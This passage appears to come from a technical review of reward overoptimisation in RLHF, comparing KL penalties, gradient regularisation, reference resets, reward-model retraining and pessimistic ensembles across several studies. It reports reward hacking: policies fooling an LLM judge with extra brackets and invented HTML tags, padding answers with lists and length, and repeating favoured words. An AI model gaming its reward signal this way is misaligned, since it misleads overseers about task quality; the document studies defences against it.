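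Liu and colleagues compared RPO with DPO on two language models with about 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. RPO won 56% of 150 comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither is strong evidence of an improvement.

The table sets these guarantees beside that of Jin and colleagues.

| Result | What the objective penalises | Pessimism | Coverage needed | What counts as success |
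|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Nothing | Yes | Comparison policy | True reward |
| Wu and colleagues | KL | No | Reference policy, at a cost of exp(2/β) | True reward minus KL penalty |
| Zhao and colleagues, KL | KL | Yes | Penalised optimum | True reward minus KL penalty |
| Ji and colleagues | KL | Yes | Penalised optimum | True reward minus KL penalty |
| Zhao and colleagues, strongly convex f | Chi-squared and similar | No | Reference policy only | True reward minus the same penalty |
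| Zhao and colleagues, forward KL | Forward KL | Yes | Penalised optimum | True reward minus forward-KL penalty |
| Kang | Nothing in the final choice | No | No explicit coefficient, but rare responses slow the rate | True reward of the top-ranked response |
| Liu and colleagues, RPO | KL, with β = 1/√N | Yes, through the adversary | Comparison policy | True reward |

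## Experiments that vary or replace the KL penalty

The theorems describe exact optima, but a real training run usually stops before reaching one, so we need experiments to find out what a KL penalty adds in practice. These experiments require some measure of true reward, and paying people to judge every version of a policy is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large reward model in place of human judges.

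### Gold and proxy rewards

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their "gold" model, whose score stands in for the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons. The proxy score is the learned reward, and they optimised GPT-3 policies against it with best-of-N or PPO.

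Let d = √KL(π ‖ π₀) be the policy's distance from its starting point. As d grew, the gold score rose and then fell, following these curves:

best-of-N: gold score = d(a − b · d)

PPO: gold score = d(a − b · log d)

The initial policy scores zero, and a and b are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under PPO, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The PPO curve can't be right very close to the start, because its slope is infinite there.

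Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy any faster.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the proxy score rises by x, the gold score then rises on average by

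x · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, and the gold score keeps rising as long as the proxy score does. The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy may reward length itself, and optimisation then makes answers longer than is useful. They attribute the b term mostly to errors of this kind.

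Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training policies with different penalty strengths against a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters. Policies that had moved the same distance from their starting point had the same gold score, whatever the penalty strength. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, so Gao and colleagues liken the penalty to early stopping. At a given distance, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was wider. For this reason, the researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other PPO experiments. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings for PPO.

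This is evidence against the KL penalty as a way to get more true reward, but it doesn't show that greedy search is safe, because the unpenalised policies still lost gold score once they had moved too far from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues could see where the gold score peaked because they had the gold model. A developer who sees only the proxy score has to guess when to stop, or guess β if they use a penalty.

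### What holds a policy back without a penalty

Setting β to zero leaves several other limits in place, including PPO's limit on each update. With a typical setting, PPO gives no further credit for raising a token's probability once it is 20% higher than under a recent version of the policy. These increases can compound, and 25 in a row would make the token 95 times as likely. Gao and colleagues note that the limit makes the distance from the initial policy grow much more slowly. It also seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why.

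A small learning rate and a small number of steps can have the same effect as a KL penalty. Suppose each training step multiplies every response's probability by exp(h · r̂) and rescales the results to sum to one, where h is the step size. After k steps the policy is proportional to π₀ · exp(hk · r̂), which is the KL-penalised solution with β = 1/(hk). In the three-response example, where C is the overrated response, a step size of 0.1 gives the β = 0.3 policy after about 33 steps, with a true reward of 0.589. After 100 steps it gives the β = 0.1 policy, with a true reward of 0.467, and further steps move the policy towards always choosing C. An unpenalised run of this kind passes through every KL-penalised optimum as it approaches greedy search. Real training follows a somewhat different path, since Gao and colleagues found different proxy scores at the same KL distance.

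The starting point also matters, because training learns only from responses that the policy actually samples. Suppose each response has its own adjustable weight, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight. Ordinary gradient ascent then changes the weight at the rate

π(y) · (r̂(y) − average r̂ under π).

In the example, this rate is initially 0.046 for B but 0.004 for C, because the policy rarely gives C. With a learning rate of 1, B's probability passes 98% after a few hundred steps and the true reward peaks at about 0.69, above the 0.589 that the best KL penalty achieves. The policy then shifts towards C, which has almost all of the probability by step 1,000. So the order in which gradient ascent makes responses more likely can protect a policy better than a KL penalty, but only temporarily. The protection is also weaker in a neural network, where a rare response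 can become more likely because it resembles common ones.

The number of steps matters even when the loss includes a KL penalty, as in DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. As the KL divergence grew, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones rose and then fell, and the PPO curve above fitted these results well. With weak penalties, most policies performed best after a quarter of one pass over the data. IPO overoptimised less than DPO and SLiC.

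Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while giving most of its probability to responses that nobody compared. The supervised term in RPO is meant to fix this weakness.

### Flat optima and accurate rewards

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different safeguard, which leaves the reward model unchanged and steers training towards policies whose responses that model is likely to score correctly.

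Their argument assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards. If two responses are within a distance δ of each other, their true rewards differ by at most Lδ, for some constant L. A learned reward that jumps by more than K between two such responses, where K is larger than Lδ, must be wrong about the difference. Let P be the probability that two responses sampled from the policy form such a pair. Then

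excess loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P,

where the excess loss is how much worse the learned reward predicts preferences between the policy's responses than the true reward would, measured by the Bradley–Terry loss. If K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

A maximum of the average learned reward is flat if small changes to the policy's weights hardly reduce that average. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on P that falls as the maximum gets flatter. A policy at a flat maximum therefore avoids the errors that show up as sharp jumps in the learned reward.

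To find flat maxima, they penalise the size of the gradient. With Ĵ for the policy's average learned reward, as before, the objective is

maximise Ĵ(π) − γ · ‖∇Ĵ(π)‖²,

where γ sets the strength and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The objective does not contain the reference policy. Computing the penalty's own gradient exactly would be expensive, so each training step estimates it:

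1. Sample responses and compute the gradient g₁ of the training loss.
2. Shift the weights by ε · g₁, with ε = 0.001, and compute the gradient g₂ there, using the same responses.
3. Restore the weights and update them along g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

In one mathematics experiment, this increased the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds. The increase was small compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the responses.

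### Reference resets

Before testing this penalty, Ackermann and colleagues looked at *reference resets*, a simpler technique that they think has a similar effect. Training keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. Earlier work introduced resets to keep the KL term from dominating the objective.

In theory, resets have the same effect as a weaker penalty. If each round reaches its exact optimum, k rounds at strength β multiply the original probabilities by exp(k · r̂/β), as does a single round at strength β/k. In the three-response example, three rounds at β = 0.3 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, with its lower true reward.

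In practice, the two differed greatly. Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models to summarise Reddit posts, using a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to label data and judge the results. They trained with a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary.

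| Policy | Supervised model | DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets. Lowering β in each round while keeping the original reference helped, but did not match them either. Where the policies should in theory be equal, the learned rewards were similar, but the gold score was much higher with resets.

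Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to changes late in each round. The gradient grows sharply after a reset and shrinks only once the learned reward has levelled off. As it shrinks, the maximum becomes flatter and the reward model predicts the gold model's preferences between current responses more accurately, so the next round starts with a more reliable reward. These measurements fit their theory, but they are correlations over a training run, and other things change along with the gradient. Resets also need many more training steps.

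### Results with the gradient penalty

Ackermann and colleagues next compared all the options on AlpacaFarm's open-ended instructions. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results. The table shows percentage win rates against reference responses.

| Method | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
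| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Every run was stopped early, based on its win rate on the training prompts. The KL penalty still improved the result by 4 to 9 points over unpenalised runs, so here it gave a benefit beyond early stopping. This disagrees with Gao and colleagues, possibly because these runs made only one update per batch of responses, which meant that PPO's limit on each update had no effect.

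The gradient penalty's lead over KL is smaller and less certain. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the entire process twice for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including the supervised training and the reward model. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in all three runs, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points, but the win rates varied by about 13 points between runs. With the most accurate reward model, the resets did best, at 42.4% against 40.2%.

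The mathematics experiments vary the quality of the reward. In one version, a program checks the final answer to a GSM8K problem. In the other, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters is given the correct answer and scores the solution from 1 to 5. Both versions add points for formatting. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The figures for the smaller policy are averages of three runs.

| Method | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
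|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the program as checker, training without a penalty worked well, and adding the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's result by about 8 points. With the language model as judge, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability without a penalty. Its accuracy collapsed while the judge's scores rose sharply, and the smaller policy learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The task and the algorithm were the same, so the difference comes from how easily a policy can exploit the reward.

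These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the KL penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for the mathematics tasks. They reused a cautious value from the earlier experiments, and a weaker penalty might have done better when the program did the checking.

Ackermann and colleagues also describe a milder problem with rule-based rewards. On the harder problems of MATH, the accuracy of a policy with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 46.3% to 54.8% without a penalty and to 57.6% with the gradient penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, the unpenalised policy improved slightly on the easiest group of problems but got worse on all the others. On the hardest group, its accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3%, whereas accuracy with the gradient penalty rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. They call this reward hacking, but it looks more like uneven learning, since the program was still marking answers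 correctly.

The theory behind the method doesn't match language models well. It assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy samples them from a Gaussian distribution. It also needs a distance between responses, which is hard to define for text. The assumption that similar responses have similar true rewards is doubtful in mathematics, where one digit can make an answer wrong. The gradient estimate also worked best when both gradients used the same responses, even though in principle the shifted policy should sample its own.

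Flat maxima can also be wrong. In the three-response example, the gradient is zero whether the policy always answers B or always answers C, so the penalty is the same for both. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that such maxima could make their method cause reward hacking, although they saw no case of it.

On the summarisation task, the gradient penalty was not clearly better than the KL penalty either. Single runs with Pythia 1B reached at most 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for the tuned KL penalty and 78.1% for resets, though the runs may not be directly comparable. Overall, the experiments are good evidence that a KL penalty can be replaced, at least for models with up to 3 billion parameters. But the replacement is also a regulariser, and training without any regulariser did worst when the policy could exploit the reward.

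### Retraining the reward model during optimisation

Another approach is to update the reward model as the policy changes. People or a stronger model compare the policy's latest responses, and the reward model is trained on these comparisons before optimisation continues.

Gao and colleagues used their PPO curve to predict the benefit. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and each new reward model is as good near the current policy as the original was near the initial one. The final gold score is then

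d(a − b · log d + b · log k).

At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 (1 + log 4) times the gain of one. They expected the formula to fail for large k.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran this experiment with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and the gold model that provided the labels had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared new responses for 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the penalty for a policy 200 nats from its reference was just 0.02 points.

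In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative, but in the fourth round it stayed positive at such distances. Retraining therefore prevented a collapse that the penalty was too weak to prevent alone. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, but reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also avoided the collapse. The benefit must come partly from the comparisons being recent, not just from having more of them. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

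Wolf and colleagues got the best results when each round started from the supervised model. When each round continued from the previous policy, a policy that had overoptimised in the second round didn't recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Restarting from the supervised model discards the policy's accumulated drift each round, which is a strong form of regularisation. They didn't test retraining with a stronger penalty, so we don't know whether one would still have helped.

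New labels may not always be necessary. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but give more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce. Their policy kept improving after one trained with standard PPO had stagnated. The method can only reuse information that the data already contain. If the weight of a comparison is the product of the two responses' probability ratios, n comparisons count as about n/C(π)² unweighted ones, where C(π) is the coverage coefficient. If the coefficient is 10, then 100,000 comparisons count as only about 1,000.

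For mathematics, a program can supply new labels throughout training. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a reward model that takes the correct answer as input alongside the policy's solution. At every training step, a program selects a solution that it classifies as correct, and a language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. *Cooper* then trains the reward model to score the original higher than the rewrite. The labels are reliable because 96% of the solutions the program accepts are correct, although it misses over a third of correct solutions.

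With a fixed reward model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy's average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from about 55% to 29%. (The paper prints an average of 38.91%, which doesn't match its five individual scores.) The learned reward rose almost to its maximum. With a continually updated reward model, accuracy rose to 58.0%. But using the program alone as the reward gave 57.5%, so most of the improvement was available without any reward model. Hong and colleagues kept a KL penalty of strength 0.001 throughout. It didn't prevent the collapse with the fixed reward model, and they didn't test the updated one without it.

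Updating a reward model once is much less effective. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy to reply to patients in counselling conversations, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' judgements. The learned reward rose throughout training, but the score on MindEval, a test of mental health support, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. About 60% of replies came to begin with "Okay". In a second experiment, on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

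Baldo and colleagues then listed the habits that the counselling policy had exploited and added about 15,000 comparisons targeting them to the original 30,000. A policy trained on the new reward model showed the same rise and fall, mostly with different habits. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. But accuracy also barely moved in Hong and colleagues' experiment, where retraining succeeded, so it is a poor measure of how well a reward model withstands optimisation. A more important difference is that Hong and colleagues updated their reward model at every step, while Baldo and colleagues updated theirs once and then kept it fixed for a whole new run. Baldo and colleagues' extra labels also came from the old reward model and an LLM judge rather than from psychologists.

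Deductions that change during training worked better. Every five steps, a language model looks for a new habit that seems to raise the reward model's score, and a judge model then deducts half a point from each reply that shows it. The counselling policy finished training with a MindEval score of 3.80 with these deductions, compared with 3.37 without them. The model that proposed the deductions was also the MindEval judge, but a different judge found a larger gap, 4.06 against 3.54. The deductions take effect only after a habit has appeared in several replies. The training loss in all these runs also still included PPO-style clipping and a KL term.

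## Experiments with ensembles and other pessimistic rewards

A pessimistic reward needs only the existing labels, while retraining a reward model usually takes new ones. In the three-response example, the deduction depended on how often each response appeared in the data. Long responses almost never repeat, so researchers have to estimate the uncertainty in other ways for real language models.

### Estimating the uncertainty

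The most common estimate comes from an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Where the data pin down a score, the members should agree, and where they don't, the members can differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the members' scores:

- the mean
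- the minimum
- the mean minus c times the variance

The mean is not pessimistic. If one of five members overrates a response by 5 points and the others are right, the mean is 1 point too high. The minimum overrates a response only if every member does.

Taking the minimum over an ensemble makes sense only if all members score on the same scale. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so one member might score every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do. The minimum would then depend only on that member. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

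A full ensemble has to stay in memory throughout policy training. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the memory needed by putting three output heads on one shared network. Another option is to measure how far a response's features lie from those in the training data, which needs only one reward model. Yu and colleagues' prediction-error method, described earlier, is one such method. Their proof that it can produce a valid pessimistic reward covers only linear models and small two-layer networks in a simplified setting.

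One can also keep a set of reward functions that fit the data about equally well, called a *confidence set*, and judge each policy by the function under which it scores lowest.

### A formula that links the deductions

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one formula. They replace the single score with a probability distribution p over the possible rewards of a response. An adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two:

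effective reward = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)].

To solve this, let W = E[exp(−r/β)], where E is the average under p, and let Q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / W. Writing out the logarithms shows that the expression in brackets equals

β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β log W.

The KL term is zero when Q = Q\* and positive otherwise, so

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2β). This is the mean minus c times the variance, with c = 1/(2β). The effective reward approaches the mean as β grows, because the adversary has less influence, and approaches the lowest reward possible under p as β falls to zero. For an ensemble, this lowest reward is the minimum over its members.

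Suppose ten reward models score C, the worthless response in the example. Eight give it 1 and two give it 0, so the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16.

| β | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.720 |
| 0.3 | 0.443 | 0.533 |
| 0.1 | 0.161 | 0.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.080 | −0.800 |

If all ten models score A and B correctly, at 0.5 and 0.7, greedy search on the effective reward picks C at β = 1 and B at β = 0.3. In the last row, the variance rule gives C a score far below the lowest score any model gives it. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the models' scores can justify such a value.

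For simplicity, they set β equal to the strength of the policy's KL penalty, though they note that the two could differ. With both at 0.1, the policy in the example earns 0.666, compared with 0.467 when C's score is simply 1. But greedy search has no KL penalty, so the shared β would be zero. The formula would then take the minimum of an ensemble, and with a normal distribution it would deduct an infinite amount from any response whose reward is at all uncertain. Greedy search therefore needs a separately chosen strength for the adversary.

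Pessimism is also an extra assumption here. With the signs reversed, the formula becomes β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the scores of responses whose reward is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues derive this version from a Bayesian interpretation of KL-penalised training that does not account for reward hacking.

The paper reports no experiments. The formula's result is only as accurate as the distribution used to compute it, and with five ensemble members, the estimated variance of a normal distribution is typically off by about 71%.

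### Ensembles with and without a KL penalty

Coste and colleagues used the gold-and-proxy design of Gao and colleagues. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels, because human labellers disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five reward models, each with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion.

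In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. With clean labels, the absence of overoptimisation is weak evidence for pessimism, because Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation hard to produce at these values of N even with a single reward model.

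The PPO experiments included runs without a KL penalty, so they test directly whether pessimism can replace one. In those runs, the minimum and the variance rule reached higher gold scores than the mean or a single reward model, but some overoptimisation remained. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. With these small reward models, then, pessimism replaced most of the penalty, but a small one was still needed. The combination of pessimism and a small penalty also remained stable when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

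With noisy labels, training on the mean moved the policy towards responses on which the ensemble members disagreed, and the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold. The deduction in the variance rule limited this shift, so the variance grew by only about 20%.

Answers could be wrong despite a high gold score. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The two pessimistic policies gave more varied answers, but one placed the airport 43 miles from the city and the other 70 miles to the east. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown.

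### Errors that all members share

An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how often this happens, using human preference data instead of labels from a gold model. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

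The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often gave their highest scores to different responses. When two models scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the highest score to the same one 40% of the time if their pretraining differed and 57% of the time if it was the same.

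Best-of-64 selection also showed the winner's curse. The average score rose by 2.21 points under the reward model that made the selection, by 1.96 under models that shared its pretraining, and by only 1.68 under models with separate pretraining. Most ensembles vary only the fine-tuning, so they miss errors that come from pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues then trained assistants with PPO against single reward models and ensembles of five. Every run had a KL penalty. The table shows the final scores, from a larger reward model, of the assistants trained against the smallest reward models, which had 220 million parameters.

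| β | Single model | Mean, shared pretraining | Mean, separate pretraining | Mean minus standard deviation, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

Separate pretraining lowered the best penalty strength from 0.1 to 0.05, but weakening the penalty further still reduced the score. With the largest reward models, however, the scores of the separately pretrained ensembles kept rising as the penalty weakened to β = 0.01, the lowest value tested. These scores may be too favourable, because the larger reward model used for scoring was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Evaluation with a prompted PaLM 2 model, which was not trained on those comparisons, showed more reward hacking.

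They also found five habits that the ensembles did not prevent:

- Assistants put about half of their answers into lists, although only 8% of answers in the preference data had that format.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- These summaries also copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also left out most of the numbers.

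In each case every ensemble member rewarded the habit, so there was no disagreement to penalise. A slight preference in the data can be enough to cause this. For example, labellers preferred slightly longer summaries, and every reward model extended that preference to lengths absent from the data.

A simple calculation shows how much an ensemble can miss. Suppose each member's error has variance s² and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. For k members, the error of their mean has variance

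s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k),

but the expected variance between the members is only s² · (1 − ρ). With five members and ρ = 0.8, the mean's error has a variance of 0.84s² while the members' scores differ with a variance of only 0.2s². A larger ensemble hardly helps, because the error variance can't fall below 0.8s². *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for policies. As the ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out and the policy approaches the one that is best for the members' shared average reward, including any bias in it.

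The members of an ensemble made from one network, like the version with three heads, probably share even more errors, since they all rely on the same features.

### One adversary for the whole policy

Deducting uncertainty from each response's score separately assumes that every score could be wrong in the worst direction at once. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton et al., 2024) avoids this assumption with a method called AdvPO, which treats the reward as a linear function of the features e(x, y) in the reward model's last layer. An adversary must choose one set of weights for all responses, from a confidence set around the fitted weights.

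Let g be the policy's average features minus the average features of some reference responses, such as good answers written by people. Let M be a matrix that sums up the features in the training data, and let b be the size of the confidence set. The adversary's best choice then lowers the policy's advantage over the reference responses by

b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

The expression has the same form as Jin and colleagues' deduction, but it uses the policy's average features instead of each response's own. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, with features v and −v, and the reference responses' features average zero. Any change in the weights that lowers one response's score raises the other's by the same amount, so AdvPO deducts nothing, whereas a separate deduction for each response would lower both scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is in general less pessimistic than making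 separate deductions.

The proof that M captures the uncertainty assumes an infinitely wide network. M also sums the features of single responses, although comparisons provide information only about differences between responses. If both responses in every pair share some feature, M counts that feature as well covered, even though its weight can't be learned from the labels.

AdvPO keeps the KL penalty, so the experiments test pessimism only as an addition to it. Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to act as assistants and to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 together with human labellers to compare the responses. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost, and the rest were ties.

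| Opponent | Assistant, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75.0 / 18.0 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55.0 / 39.0 |
| Same uncertainty, deducted from each response | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67.0 / 30.0 |
| Ensemble of three reward models with 3 billion parameters each | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77.0 / 20.0 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74.0 / 17.0 |

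Much of AdvPO's lead over PPO on summaries seems to come from the reference responses. The lead fell from 57 points to 16 when PPO used them too, and the smaller figure is the better estimate of what the adversary contributes. The ensemble is also a weak baseline, since its members were less than half the size of AdvPO's reward model.

AdvPO also beat an ensemble built from LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to one shared model, by 65.5% to 19.0% on the assistant task. That method comes from *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), which likewise subtracts uncertainty from the reward in addition to using a KL penalty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also uses both penalties, and its reward model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response.

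### Pessimism about preferences

Some methods replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two responses and predicts how likely the first is to be preferred. Unlike a reward model, it can represent circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) show that pessimism can fail badly with such models.

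Suppose response 1 always beats response 2, and no comparison includes response 3. A pessimistic policy maximises its win rate against the worst opponent under the worst preferences that fit the data. If it always gives response 1, the opponent can choose response 3, which might always beat response 1, so its guaranteed win rate is zero. Giving responses 1 and 3 equally often guarantees a win rate of 25%, the highest possible. The pessimistic policy therefore gives the unknown response half the time, whereas a policy trained on a pessimistic reward would have avoided it.

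Gupta and colleagues address this by letting the opponent use only responses that the data cover well. They prove that the resulting policy wins at least nearly half the time against any such policy. Their practical algorithm, P3O, only approximates this. The policy competes with an average of its own recent versions, while the preference model is trained to lower the policy's win rate, with a penalty for departing from its original predictions on the training data. A variant called PRPO does the same with a reward model. In the language model experiments, they switched off the part of P3O that steers the opponent towards the data, because the reference policy was already similar to the source of the data.

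They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts and an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model as an assistant. The baselines were DPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, with hyperparameters tuned to prevent reward hacking. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the results. On summaries, P3O beat DPO 65% of the time and REINFORCE 63% of the time. On the assistant task, P3O beat DPO 69% of the time and REINFORCE 54% of the time, but PRPO beat REINFORCE only 46% of the time. Nash-EMA, a preference-based method without pessimism, beat P3O 67% of the time, but its answers were about 40 to 50% longer and more than half were lists. P3O did much better against Nash-EMA when the judging criteria also included brevity.

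Gupta and colleagues describe their methods as relying on pessimism instead of KL regularisation, but the objective still contains a KL penalty, so the comparison doesn't show that pessimism works without one. Their summarisation results also show that KL divergence can be a poor measure of reward hacking. REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy than P3O and PRPO did, but its summaries became much longer than those in the data, while P3O and PRPO produced summaries that matched the average length of the preferred summaries.

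### Distance from the supervised model's responses

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (October 2025) combines a different reward model, InfoRM, with a reward penalty that replaces the KL penalty. InfoRM compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Its training loss penalises the information in this list, so the model tends to discard details that don't help predict preferences.

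The deduction, called IBL, measures how far a response's list s lies from those of the supervised model's responses, which have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

The distance D is measured in standard deviations of the supervised model's responses in each direction, so a shift of 1 counts as 10 where the standard deviation is 0.1 and as 0.5 where it is 2. PPO then maximises r̂ − γD with no KL term, where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

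The paper proves that this is equivalent to a form of pessimism about the reward. But D is large when a response is unusual for the supervised model, whether or not the labels cover it. IBL therefore also penalises the policy for moving away from the reference, measured by the features of its responses instead of their probabilities. This penalty also lowers the reward for good responses with unusual features.

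The experiments used four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM with IBL won and lost against the same reward model with a KL penalty or with no penalty.

| Policy | KL, helpfulness | KL, harmlessness | No penalty, helpfulness | No penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 |
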